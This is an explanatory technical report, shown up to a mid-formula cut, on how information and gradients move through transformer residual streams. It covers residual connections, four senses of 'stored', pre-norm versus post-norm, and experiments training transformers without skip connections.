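# Where information is represented inside transformer residual streams

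## What the residual stream is, and what it could mean to store something in it

The residual stream is the vector that a transformer language model, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current chatbots, maintains for each token of a text while it computes what should come next. Each layer adds something to this vector rather than replacing it, and passes the sum on. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how such models work internally, often treat this running sum as the model's working memory. But residual connections, which produce the sum, are older than the transformer, and engineers introduced them to make very deep networks trainable.

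### The architecture

Decoder-only transformers such as GPT-2 and Llama take a text and give a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A learned table, the embedding matrix, supplies a vector for each token in the text, and that vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) puts the vector's length, d, at hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

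Each layer has two sublayers, an attention block and an MLP block. The attention block moves information between tokens. It consists of several heads working in parallel, and each head multiplies every incoming vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The head takes the dot products of the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and a softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head's output is the weighted sum of the corresponding values, multiplied by a fourth matrix. Because later tokens are excluded, no information flows backwards through the text. The MLP block works on one token at a time. It uses a matrix to expand the token's vector to a larger size, typically four times d, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (the "neurons"), and uses another matrix to reduce the result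 to size d.

Before either sublayer does its work, a normalisation step rescales the input to a standard size. RMSNorm, the version in Llama 2, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies by learned factors. Modern models consistently normalise before each block rather than after it, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, note, and the name for this design is "pre-norm". Only the sublayer gets the rescaled copy. The vector on the main path stays as it was, and the sublayer's output joins it by plain addition:

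$$m_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{\ell}\big(N(x_1^{\ell-1}),\dots,N(x_i^{\ell-1})\big)$$

$$x_i^{\ell} = m_i^{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}\big(N(m_i^{\ell})\big)$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the residual vector at token i after layer ℓ, $m_i^{\ell}$ is its value halfway through the layer, and N is the normalisation. Writing $a_i^{k}$ and $f_i^{k}$ for what the attention and MLP blocks of layer k add, and substituting each line into the next, gives

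$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{0} + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\big(a_i^{k} + f_i^{k}\big)$$

A residual vector is the token's embedding plus everything that any sublayer has added at that position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the same sum but omits normalisation from the notation. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector once more, and an unembedding matrix turns the vector at the final token into a score, or logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. A softmax converts the logits into probabilities.

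A transformer's residual vectors form a grid, with a column for each token of the text and a row for each layer. Each token has its own residual stream, so the phrase "the residual stream" is slightly misleading. Information travels up a column along the residual stream and across columns through attention, which *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes as two axes. Newer models keep this basic layout. *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, an overview last updated in April 2026, finds DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 structurally similar to GPT-2 from 2019, despite newer position encodings, attention variants and activation functions.

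### One forward pass by hand

In this invented example, a model has a residual stream of three numbers, one layer and no normalisation. The text is "dogs often", and the only continuations that matter are "bark" and "barks". The embedding of "dogs" is (1, 0, 0), where the first number is 1 for a plural noun and −1 for a singular one. The embedding of "often" is (0, 1, 0).

The layer has one attention head, which copies the first number of whatever it attends to. At "often" it puts a weight of 0.8 on "dogs" and 0.2 on "often" itself, so its output is 0.8 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 0, 0) = (0.8, 0, 0). Adding this to the embedding gives (0.8, 1, 0). The MLP has one neuron. It sums the first two numbers, subtracts 1, and replaces a negative result by zero; twice the outcome goes into the third slot. At "often" the neuron's value is 0.8 + 1 − 1 = 0.8, so the MLP adds (0, 0, 1.6). At "dogs" the head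 can attend only to "dogs". The whole grid then looks like this:

| | "dogs" | "often" |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| After attention | (2, 0, 0) | (0.8, 1, 0) |
| After the MLP | (2, 0, 2) | (0.8, 1, 1.6) |

Suppose the unembedding scores "bark" as half the first number plus the third, and "barks" as the negative of that. The numbers in the bottom right cell then give "bark" a score of 0.4 + 1.6 = 2 and "barks" a score of −2. The softmax turns these scores into a 98% probability for "bark".

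Because the unembedding is linear, the score splits by source: nothing from the embedding, 0.4 from attention, and 1.6 from the MLP. Ferrando and colleagues show how the same split works for a full-sized model, and much interpretability work relies on it. However, removing the attention head's output lowers the score for "bark" to zero, not just by 0.4, because the neuron then gets 0 + 1 − 1 and the MLP adds nothing. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* makes the general point that the updates add up, but each depends nonlinearly on the ones before it, so changing an early update also changes later ones. The same note points out that even a network with no residual connections can be written as a weighted sum, with weight one on the last layer's output and zero on all the others. Being able to write the output as a sum is therefore weak evidence about how the model works.

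### Two accounts of one connection

The residual connection comes from image recognition. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) addressed the problem that, past a certain depth, extra layers made a network worse even on its own training data. A deeper network can always match a shallower one if the added layers pass their input through unchanged, but training failed to find that solution. They therefore had each small group of layers compute a correction F(x) and added the input back, so that the output is F(x) + x. A group that has nothing useful to do then only needs to push F towards zero. Their stated purpose was to make training easier, not to store information.

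In *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) wrote out the unrolled sum and pointed out that signals can pass directly between any two layers, forwards during computation and backwards during training. The backward signals are gradients, the derivatives used to update the weights. The original transformer of 2017 put a residual connection around every attention and MLP block (*KnowledgeDebugger*, 2026).

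The idea of the stream as memory comes mostly from Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic. They described the stream as a "communication channel" that does no processing itself and through which all the layers communicate. In their terms, a sublayer "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the vector by its input weights, and "writes" to it when it adds its output. Different sublayers can write along different directions of the vector without changing each other's contributions. They wrote that "once added, information persists in a subspace unless another layer actively deletes it," and compared the stream's dimensions to memory or bandwidth. In the toy model, the 1 in the second slot of "often" is still there at the end because no sublayer added a −1.

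This is right as arithmetic, but as a description of trained models it is more of a starting assumption, and the same authors gave reasons to doubt it. Halfway through a 50-layer model, about a hundred times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions, so their outputs have to share directions. The authors also saw hints that some neurons and heads erase what earlier layers wrote. Later papers often state the memory reading without these qualifications. *Residual Matrix Transformers* (Mak and Flanigan, 2025) opens by describing the stream as "a memory bus" in which layers store and access features. A feature here is a property of the text, or of the model's intermediate reasoning, that the model represents.

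The two accounts are compatible, since one connection can do both jobs, but they lead to different expectations about what goes wrong when someone removes it. *A Reproducibility Study of Partial Residual Ablations in Pre-LN Transformers* (2026) argues that removing a residual connection disrupts the shared structure of reading and writing, as well as making optimisation harder.

### Weights and activations

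A language model can hold information in its weights and in its activations, and "memory" is used loosely for both. The weights are the numbers in the model's matrices, which are set by training and then stay the same for every prompt. The activations are the vectors the model computes afresh for each prompt, and they include every residual vector. Badger (2026) says in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* that, with slight oversimplification, information from training is stored in the weights and information from the current input is stored in the activations.

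In the toy model, the weights contain the rule that a plural subject goes with "bark", and the activations contain the information that this particular subject is plural. If the input is instead "dog often", with an embedding of (−1, 0, 0) for "dog", the same weights give "barks" a probability of 69%. A fact learned in training can also appear in the stream, but only when some sublayer's weights write it there for the current prompt.

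When a model generates text, the software usually keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache so that attention can reuse them, and it no longer needs the residual vectors they came from. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) uses "activation memory" to mean a transformer's cached keys and values. A later token can get from an earlier one only what the key and value matrices extracted from the earlier token's residual vectors, which may be much less than those vectors contained.

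### Four meanings of "stored"

Suppose someone reports that the residual stream stores X, where X might be the number of a sentence's subject or the name of a city. The report can mean any of four things:

- X is *carried* by a residual vector if the vector depends on X, so that complete knowledge of the vector would tell something about X. Whether anyone can do the decoding doesn't matter.
- X is *readable* if a simple decoder recovers it. The usual decoder is a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries; a lens, which turns the vector into a ranking of vocabulary words, is another.
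- X is *persistent* if it stays readable in the same form over many layers, so that a probe fitted at one layer still works much further up.
- X is *used* if altering X in the vector changes what the model goes on to compute.

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) draws similar distinctions in its review of what neuroscientists, philosophers and computer scientists mean by "representation". It separates carrying information from whether that information is useful for some goal, is in a usable format, and is actually used. Its example of a bad format is the retina's output, which contains the identity of the object in view but needs a lot of further processing by the brain before a linear decoder could pick it out. This report's list also includes persistence, which the paper's does not, because the comparison with memory depends on it.

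An invented example shows how the four can differ. Let s be +1 if the subject is plural and −1 if it is singular, and let q be +1 if the sentence is a question and −1 if not. Suppose that after layer 4 of some larger model, the residual vector at "often" has s × q in its first slot and q in its second, and nothing else in it depends on s. The subject's number is carried, since multiplying the two slots gives s. But in these two slots, plural sentences lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and singular ones at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Each pair sits at opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates the two pairs, and a linear probe on this vector fails.

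If layer 5 does the multiplication and writes s into the third slot, a probe can read it immediately. If layer 6 then adds −s to the same slot, the probe fails again, so s was readable but not persistent. If no layer cancels s, the probe from layer 5 may keep working through the last layer. But it's possible that no later matrix gives the third slot any weight. Flipping the slot's sign would then leave the output unchanged (the root mean square stays the same, so RMSNorm scales the other slots as before), and the model would have a persistent copy of s that it never uses. If the unembedding of "bark" does give that slot some weight, the flip changes the verb.

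The only thing all the other senses of storage require is that the stream carries X. They don't form a sequence in which each sense requires the one before. For example, layer 5 used s at a point where no linear probe could find it. A model might also write something at one layer, use it at the next and erase it immediately, so that it is used but doesn't persist.

Carrying information is a very weak requirement. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last token of a standard decoder-only transformer. In this sense, the last vector carries the exact prompt. The proof uses the fact that the distance between the two vectors is a real-analytic function of the weights, a kind of smooth function that is zero either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero.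 Some choice of weights separates the prompts, so the distance isn't zero everywhere. Random initial weights therefore fall outside the measure-zero set with probability one, and gradient descent doesn't move them into it. In billions of comparisons across six models, the researchers found no two prompts that produced the same vector.

Nikolaou and colleagues have an algorithm that recovers prompts exactly, but it needs the vectors at every position and tries out candidate tokens one position at a time. Badger trained decoders to rebuild a text from the last token's vector alone. For texts of 512 tokens, they got 5.3% of the tokens right with Llama 3.1 1b and 5.6% with Qwen 3 0.6b. The same procedure got 4.7% right with a small untrained transformer, so decoders with a budget of about a day on one fast graphics processor could recover very little from the trained models' vectors. For texts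 of 16 tokens, the two trained models reached about 35%. Whether information is readable depends on the decoder and the amount of effort, so a claim that leaves these out is hard to assess.

Real networks can also contain information that a probe can read but the model barely uses. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) found that probes on small transformers processing nested brackets could decode the nesting depth, a distance between brackets, and which open bracket was on top of the stack. Erasing the directions for depth and distance from the stream had almost no effect on performance, while blocking attention to the top-of-stack bracket ruined it. Only the first intervention edited the stream itself, so the result for depth and distance is the clearer evidence about how the model uses the stream. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) found a related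 gap in Pythia-6.9B, where a probe could tell from the hidden states whether a subject was singular or plural earlier in training than the model's own unembedding expressed it.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) measures use by information alone. It defines available information as the mutual information between the correct value and the hidden state (how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other), and used information as the mutual information between the correct value and the model's answer. The ratio of used to available information measures how much is lost on the way to the output. It can't show which direction in the vector the model relied on. To find that, researchers have to change the vector and see how the output changes.

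To be a working memory in any interesting sense, the stream must do more than carry information. Sublayers must write information that lasts for at least some layers and that later sublayers use. The training account doesn't require this, because residual connections could help gradient descent even if each sublayer used only what the previous one had written. How far trained models go beyond that is an empirical question, and so is how precisely we can locate a given X by layer, token and direction. The answer may well differ from one X to the next.

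## How the residual connection carries gradients

Training adjusts a model's weights in small steps to reduce the loss, which is low when the model gives the correct next token a high probability. Each step uses gradients computed backwards from the loss through the layers, so training can adjust an early sublayer's weights using only the gradient signal that reaches them. Residual connections have a large effect on how much of that signal gets through.

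### The backward pass

Put the residual vectors of all tokens end to end in one long vector, and call it $z_k$ after the k-th sublayer. Each sublayer then computes

$$z_k = z_{k-1} + s_k(z_{k-1})$$

where $s_k$ is an attention or MLP block together with the normalisation of its input. The Jacobian of $s_k$, written $J_k$, is the matrix that says how a small change to the sublayer's input changes its output. A small change to $z_{k-1}$ affects $z_k$ both through the plain copy and through the sublayer, so the Jacobian of the whole step is $I + J_k$, where I is the identity matrix. With K sublayers and a loss $\mathcal{L}$, the chain rule gives

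$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_j} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_K}\,(I+J_K)(I+J_{K-1})\cdots(I+J_{j+1})$$

and multiplying out the brackets gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_j} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_K}\Big(I + \sum_{k} J_k + \sum_{k>i} J_k J_i + \dots + J_K\cdots J_{j+1}\Big)$$

Each term corresponds to a route through the network that goes either through each sublayer (contributing a factor of $J_k$) or around it (contributing $I$). The term $I$ corresponds to the route around all of them, along which the gradient at the top of the stream reaches $z_j$ unchanged, however many layers lie between. Without residual connections, each bracket would be $J_k$, and only the last term would remain.

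By differentiating the unrolled sum, Kaiming He and colleagues showed in 2016 that the gradient contains a direct term, which passes through the residual connections unchanged, plus terms that pass through the sublayers. They added that the gradient is unlikely to vanish, since the other terms would have to cancel the direct one for every example in a training batch. For a stream of one number and 20 sublayers, each with a derivative of 0.1, the total gradient is 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, with residual connections and 0.1²⁰ = 10⁻²⁰ without them. Partial cancellation is still possible. If each derivative is −0.1, the total with residual connections is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, because the other terms cancel most of the direct term of 1.

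### The toy model in reverse

In the "dogs often" model, the loss depends on the final vector only through the score for "bark", because the score for "barks" is its negative. So it's enough to follow the gradient of that score. The score is half the first number plus the third, which makes the gradient at the top of the stream (0.5, 0, 1). Four routes lead from there to the embedding of "often":

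| Route | Gradient at the embedding of "often" |
|---|---|
| Around both sublayers | (0.5, 0, 1) |
| Through the MLP only | (2, 2, 0) |
| Through attention only | (0.1, 0, 0) |
| Through attention and the MLP | (0.4, 0, 0) |
| Total | (3, 2, 1) |

The MLP's row comes from its neuron, which sums the first two slots and writes twice the result to the third. The attention head copies the first number of "often" with a weight of 0.2, so it passes back a fifth of the first entry and nothing else. (The toy head's weights are constants. In a real model, gradients also flow through the queries and keys.)

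Without residual connections, the only route runs through both sublayers, and in this example that route fails too. The head passes on only (0.8, 0, 0), so the 1 in the second slot of "often" never reaches the neuron. The neuron computes 0.8 + 0 − 1 = −0.2 and outputs zero. Both continuations then get a probability of 50%, and the gradient below the neuron is exactly zero, so this example can't train the weights there.

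The gradient at the embedding of "dogs" is (2, 0, 0), of which 0.4 comes through attention alone and 1.6 through both attention and the MLP. None of it bypasses both sublayers, because only attention connects one token's residual stream to another's. A gradient that starts at one token and ends at an earlier one therefore has to pass through at least one attention block, and the undiminished term runs only along a single token's stream.

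### Where the normalisation goes

The direct term stays intact only if addition is the only operation on the main path. Kaiming He and colleagues tested this in an image classifier with 110 layers, grouped into 54 residual blocks. When they halved the signal on every shortcut, which multiplies the direct term by 0.5⁵⁴ (about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷), training failed. When they also halved the blocks' outputs, the network trained, but its error was 12.35%, compared with 6.61% for the unmodified network. Moving a normalisation step to just after the addition raised the error from 6.61% to 8.17%.

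The original transformer had that last arrangement, now called post-norm. It computes $z_k = N(z_{k-1} + s_k(z_{k-1}))$, and the Jacobian of a step is $J_N(I + J_k)$, where $J_N$ is the Jacobian of the normalisation. Even the route around every sublayer now collects a factor of $J_N$ each time. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, worked out this factor for LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. If y is the incoming vector minus its mean, written as a row, then

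$$J_N = \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\lVert y\rVert}\Big(I-\frac{y^{\top}y}{\lVert y\rVert^2}\Big)\Big(I-\frac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}^{\top}\mathbf{1}\Big)$$

The brackets remove two directions, those of y and the all-ones vector, and leave the others unchanged. The number in front determines how the direct term shrinks with depth. At the start of training, a normalised vector has a squared length of about d, and the MLP adds about d/2, so the next normalisation multiplies everything by √(2/3), or about 0.82. Between layer l and the top layer L, this comes to $(2/3)^{(L-l)/2}$, which is less than 1% for 24 layers. This is one factor in an estimate that assumes random initial weights and evenly spread attention, so it shows how the direct term shrinks but doesn't give the size of the whole gradient.

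Pre-norm puts the normalisation inside $s_k$, which leaves the identity term intact. The stream also grows as sublayers add to it. After l layers, its expected squared length is between (1 + l/2)d and (1 + 3l/2)d. Normalising a longer vector means dividing by a larger number, so $J_k$ shrinks with depth and each $I + J_k$ gets closer to the identity. Xiong and colleagues measured gradients in small translation models before training. The gradients rose towards the output under post-norm and stayed nearly level under pre-norm.

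Post-norm transformers usually need a warm-up, in which training starts with very small steps and gradually enlarges them. On a German-to-English task, a post-norm model reached a BLEU score (a measure of overlap with human translations) of about 34 with warm-up and 8.45 without it. A pre-norm model reached about 34 without warm-up. Xiong and colleagues attribute the instability to gradients that are too large near the output, rather than to gradients that vanish in lower layers. *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers* (2020) finds vanishing gradients at the start of training only in post-norm decoders, not in post-norm encoders. Under pre-norm, the lower layers tend to get the larger gradients. *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) describes a conjecture that gradients aren't the direct cause of the instability, and that post-norm models depend more heavily on their sublayers'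 outputs, which makes the model's output shift too much. Pre-norm preserves the direct term algebraically, but it is less certain how much of its practical advantage comes from that.

### What went wrong in deep plain networks

Kaiming He and colleagues, who invented residual connections, wrote in 2015 that the difficulty of training very deep networks was "unlikely to be caused by vanishing gradients". They thought careful initialisation and normalisation had largely solved the problem of vanishing or exploding gradients. Their plain networks, which had no residual connections, used batch normalisation, which rescales activations using statistics from a batch of examples, and they checked that the gradients had healthy sizes. The usual history still says that very deep networks failed because their gradients vanished or exploded, and that residual connections fixed this. *Machine learning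 development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026) gives the same explanation for the failure.

On the ImageNet photo collection, a plain network with 34 layers had an error of 28.54%, only slightly higher than the 27.94% for 18 layers. With residual connections, the errors were 25.03% for 34 layers and 27.88% for 18, so the extra depth helped. Kaiming He and colleagues conjectured that deep plain networks might converge exponentially slowly. Training for three times as many steps didn't fix the problem, and they left its cause to future work. Their 2016 derivation explains why gradients don't vanish in residual networks, but it isn't evidence that vanishing gradients caused the problem in plain ones.

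Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, measured gradients along different routes through a trained image network of 54 blocks. Each route goes through some blocks and skips the others. They sent gradients back along randomly chosen routes and found that the size fell roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on the route. More than 95% of all routes go through 19 to 35 blocks, but almost all of the gradient came from routes through 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of the total. They then trained a new network with a random 23 of the 54 blocks active in each batch, so that training used mainly these short routes. Its error was 5.96%, against 6.10% for ordinary training, which isn't a significant difference. Veit and colleagues concluded that residual networks avoid vanishing gradients by offering shorter routes,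 not by preserving gradients through their whole depth.

Gradients can also be a reasonable size and still be useless. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how correlated the gradients are for two different inputs. In a randomly initialised plain network, the correlation halves with each layer, and after 50 layers the gradients look like white noise. An adjustment that helps on one input then gives almost no information about what would help on a similar one. With residual connections alone, the correlation still shrinks by a quarter per layer. With batch normalisation as well, it falls only as one over the square root of the depth.

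Conditioning is another explanation that fits the original conjecture about slow convergence well. The loss may curve steeply in some directions and gently in others, and the condition number κ is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. Steps must be short enough for the steep directions, so progress along the gentle ones is slow. For a simple bowl-shaped loss, *Theoretical characterisation of the Gauss-Newton conditioning in Neural Networks* (Zhao, Singh and Lucchi, 2024) gives (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) as the best guaranteed factor by which the error shrinks per step. At that rate, cutting the error tenfold takes about 12 steps if κ is 10 and about 1,150 if κ is 1,000. The paper proves bounds on a closely related condition number and shows how residual connections can improve it, though mostly for networks without nonlinear functions.

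MacDonald, Valmadre and colleagues (2022), in *On skip connections and normalisation layers in deep optimisation*, link training speed to the singular values of each layer's Jacobian, which measure how much the Jacobian stretches or shrinks vectors in different directions. Residual connections tend to move these values away from zero. From this they predicted that some simple changes to residual networks would speed up training, and experiments on four image datasets supported the prediction. They also cite work suggesting that residual connections are sufficient but not necessary for good training.

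All of these accounts come from image networks or simplified models. Transformers have a further problem, because attention takes weighted averages of token vectors, and repeated averaging makes the vectors alike. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved in *Attention is not all you need* that in a stack of attention layers with neither residual connections nor MLPs, all tokens converge to the same vector. They showed that the tokens' distance from being identical after each layer is at most a constant times the cube of the distance before it. If the constant is 1 and the distance starts at 0.5, it falls to at most 0.125, then 0.002, then less than a hundred-millionth. This is called rank collapse, because a matrix whose rows are all the same has rank one. Residual connections can prevent it because they carry the original, distinct vectors around every layer to the top.

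Dong and colleagues also removed the residual connections from three existing language models, BERT, Albert and XLNet, and ran them on excerpts from Wikipedia biographies. The tokens quickly became alike in all three. They caution that the trained MLPs received inputs unlike any from their training, and that retraining would probably slow the collapse.

Rank collapse happens in the forward pass, but it also harms training. In *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent on Learning Transformers with Residual Connections*, Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) analysed a single-layer transformer in which the speed of training depends on the smallest singular value of the attention layer's output. In an extreme case where attention averages all tokens equally, that output has rank one, its smallest singular value is zero, and the loss stops falling. The residual connection helps training here by adding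 the input back to the output, which restores full rank if the input had it.

### Is the stream mainly a gradient path?

A sceptic about the memory account could argue as follows:

1. Engineers introduced residual connections to make deep networks trainable.
2. The connections achieve this by giving gradients a direct way back.
3. A component introduced for one purpose does nothing else.
4. So the residual stream is a path for gradients, and calling it a memory is a mistake.

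The historical premise is right about the purpose of residual connections, but He and colleagues also described the forward effect in 2015, writing that with their shortcuts "all information is always passed through". The premise about gradients is partly right. The gradient does contain a direct term, but short routes, correlated gradients, better conditioning and protection from rank collapse could each help explain why training improves, and protection from rank collapse works through the forward pass.

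The residual connection was introduced to help training, but it can also serve other purposes, because gradient descent finds weights that lower the loss by any means the architecture allows, whatever the designers intended. Batch normalisation, for example, was designed to stop the distribution of each layer's inputs from shifting during training, but Balduzzi and colleagues point out that it also changes which neurons are active together and how gradients correlate.

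Ease of training is enough to explain why transformers have residual connections, so their presence is not evidence that models use the residual stream as a memory.

The residual connection cannot be a path for gradients alone, because the $I$ in $I + J_k$ is the derivative of the plain copy of $z_{k-1}$ in the forward computation. In the toy model, raising the third number of the "often" embedding by 0.01 raises the third number of the final vector by 0.01, and the same coefficient of 1 multiplies the score's gradient on its way back to the embedding. If the shortcut multiplies the vector by 0.5, it halves the gradient too. Post-norm likewise scales down the older contents of the stream in the forward pass and the gradient in the backward pass by the same factor.

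De and Smith (2020) rely on this symmetry in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*. They argue that batch normalisation helps deep residual networks because it makes each block's output small compared with the copied input, which preserves the signal in both directions. To test this, they removed the normalisation and multiplied each block's output by a learnable number that started at one over the square root of the number of blocks. A 1,000-layer network then reached 94.2% accuracy, compared with 94.6% with batch normalisation. When the number started at 1 instead, even a 100-layer network could not be trained.

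Changing the training method can separate the residual connection's gradient path from its forward path. MacDonald and colleagues mention work that does this by moving the residual connections out of the model and into the optimiser. In a standard transformer with ordinary training, though, the gradient path always comes with the forward one.

A fully trained model would answer every prompt exactly as before if we deleted the loss, the optimiser and the code for the backward pass, because it computes no gradients in ordinary use. In the toy model, deleting the residual connections as well lowers the score for "bark" from 2 to 0. The connections therefore contribute to the trained model's answer by carrying vectors forwards.

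This shows only that the stream carries information. Each sublayer might still respond only to what the previous sublayer wrote. The toy model isn't like this, since its neuron adds two numbers, one that attention has just written and one that came from the embedding.

The measurements by Veit and colleagues count against the possibility that blocks respond only to their immediate predecessors in trained image networks too. The gradient along a route measures the effect of a small forward change along that route, and the routes that mattered skipped at least 37 of the 54 blocks. Most of those routes would have carried no gradient if each block responded only to the one before it. Later blocks in these networks are therefore sensitive to older contents of the stream, but the measurements don't show what those contents represent or whether language models behave the same way.

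## What happens when the residual connections are removed

One way to test what residual connections do in a language model is to train a transformer without them. Several groups have done this since 2023, and the best of their models now come fairly close to the performance of standard transformers. However, several of the methods that make these models trainable bring back a copying path inside the sublayers. This is one reason the results don't show that transformers can do without the residual stream as a store of information, or that residual connections are only a training aid.

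Researchers call these models "skipless", since "skip connection" is another name for a residual connection. A skipless layer computes

$$m_i^{\ell} = \mathrm{Attn}^{\ell}\big(N(x_1^{\ell-1}),\dots,N(x_i^{\ell-1})\big), \qquad x_i^{\ell} = \mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}\big(N(m_i^{\ell})\big)$$

so the vector at a token's position is just the output of the latest sublayer. Whatever an earlier sublayer computed is lost unless every sublayer since then has passed it on.

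### Removing the connections and changing nothing else

An otherwise ordinary deep transformer hardly learns without residual connections. In *Deep Transformers Without Shortcuts*, Bobby He, Martens and colleagues (2023) trained a 36-layer decoder-only model without them on Wikipedia articles, and its training loss stuck at about 7.5. That loss corresponds to a perplexity of about 1,800, meaning the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 1,800 tokens. Neither keeping the normalisation layers nor adjusting the MLPs' activation functions helped. The researchers attributed the failure to the rank collapse that Dong and colleagues had described, which was already visible before training.

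The two residual connections in each layer aren't equally important. In *A Reproducibility Study of Partial Residual Ablations in Pre-LN Transformers*, Pratik Kumar Babariya trained GPT-style models with 124 million parameters on web text and removed one kind of connection at a time:

| Residual connections kept | Validation loss | Equivalent perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Around attention and MLP | 4.577 | 97 |
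| Around attention only | 6.037 | 419 |
| Around the MLP only | 7.569 | 1,937 |
| None | 7.584 | 1,966 |

The first three losses are averages over five runs, and the last comes from a single run. The models without residual connections around attention did barely better than the one with no residual connections. *Always Skip Attention* describes a similar pattern in vision transformers, which process images. Their attention fails to train without its residual connection, while the other parts still work fairly well without theirs.

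Babariya's results are somewhat uncertain because they varied between implementations and runs. He first used models with 10 million parameters, trained to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time. In his first implementation, removing either connection was as harmful as removing both, with a loss of about 3.35 compared with 1.48 for the full model. In a second implementation, models that kept only the attention connections reached 1.60. A repeat on different hardware averaged 2.59, with a standard deviation of 0.54, and a later series of eight runs gave 1.58. He didn't find the cause. The baseline also varied, as an earlier 124-million-parameter run with both connections had reached 3.26 rather than 4.58. Removing the attention connections did more damage in both of his controlled series, but the size of the difference is uncertain. Training was also short, at 3,000 steps for the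 small models and 20,000 for the larger ones.

To find out why models with only the attention connections did so much better, Babariya limited how far back each attention block could attend, though only in the small models. When each character could attend only to itself, the loss was 2.491. When it could also attend to the previous character, the loss fell to 1.570. Wider windows lowered it only slightly, to 1.517 at best, but even one step back per layer lets information travel six characters across six layers. He concluded that communication between positions accounts for much of the recovery. But a model that can't attend to any earlier characters will predict badly with or without residual connections, so the large initial drop may mostly measure the value of context. Babariya acknowledges that he would need to run the same test on models with other connections to tell these explanations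 apart.

The models without the attention connections could attend to all the preceding text, yet their loss was 3.350, much worse than the 2.491 of a model that sees only the current character. They apparently hadn't learned to use even the current character properly. One possible explanation is rank collapse, which would erase the differences between tokens. Another is that training broke down. In the first implementation, the recorded gradient in the first layer's MLP rounded to zero from step 300 onwards in every model with missing connections.

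### Putting the copy inside attention

Bobby He and colleagues made skipless models trainable by controlling what attention does at the start of training. They began with a model that has no residual connections, normalisation or MLPs. If all heads in a layer use the same attention weights, the final vectors are

$$X_L = (A_L A_{L-1}\cdots A_1)\,X_0\,W$$

Each row of $X_0$ is a token's embedding, $A_\ell$ is the matrix of attention weights in layer ℓ, and W is the product of all the value and output matrices. W mixes the entries within each vector. If the initial value and output matrices are orthogonal, W only rotates or reflects the vectors, which leaves their lengths and the angles between them unchanged. Any collapse must then come from the product of the attention matrices, which mixes tokens.

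For example, suppose there are two tokens. The first can attend only to itself, so it never changes. The second always attends equally to the first and to itself, so the difference between them halves at every layer. After 36 layers, the difference is less than a ten-billionth of its original size.

The simplest remedy is to replace each $A_\ell$ with $\alpha I + \beta A_\ell$, where α starts at 1 and β at 0. Each token initially receives only its own vector, and training can gradually mix in the others. Bobby He and colleagues called this Value-SkipInit. They acknowledged that it amounts to a skip connection around the value computation, so the model isn't strictly skipless.

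Their two other methods let tokens mix from the start but choose in advance how similar they become. If $\Sigma_\ell$ is the desired table of similarities after layer ℓ, one can write it as $L_\ell L_\ell^{\top}$, with $L_\ell$ zero above the diagonal, and set

$$A_\ell = L_\ell L_{\ell-1}^{-1}$$

Neighbouring factors cancel when the layers' matrices are multiplied, so the total mixing depends on the target similarity at the final layer, not on the number of layers. In the two-token example, suppose the embeddings are perpendicular and equally long, and the target similarity rises from 0 to 0.8. The second token ends up as 0.8 times the first embedding plus 0.6 times its own, whether the model has 3 layers or 300.

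Softmax weights sum to 1, so they can't directly produce these two values, which sum to 1.4. The researchers therefore rescaled each position's output by a fixed factor. They also started the query weights at zero, so that the initial attention pattern came from a fixed bias added to the attention scores.

The better method, E-SPA, makes the similarity between two tokens' representations fall with the distance between them. At the top layer, the default setting gives a similarity of about 0.995 for neighbouring tokens and 0.61 for tokens 100 positions apart. With E-SPA, a 32-layer model without residual connections or normalisation matched a standard transformer's loss on web text, but only after about five times as many training steps. Longer training also helped a deeper model nearly catch up with a shallower one. On Wikipedia text, the loss of a 108-layer version was 0.30 higher than that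 of a 36-layer version after 100,000 steps, but only 0.01 higher after a million.

He and Hofmann (2023), in *Simplifying Transformer Blocks*, recovered the lost speed. Their main experiments used 18-layer decoder-only models trained on program code. They started with attention matrices of the form

$$\alpha I + \beta A - \gamma C$$

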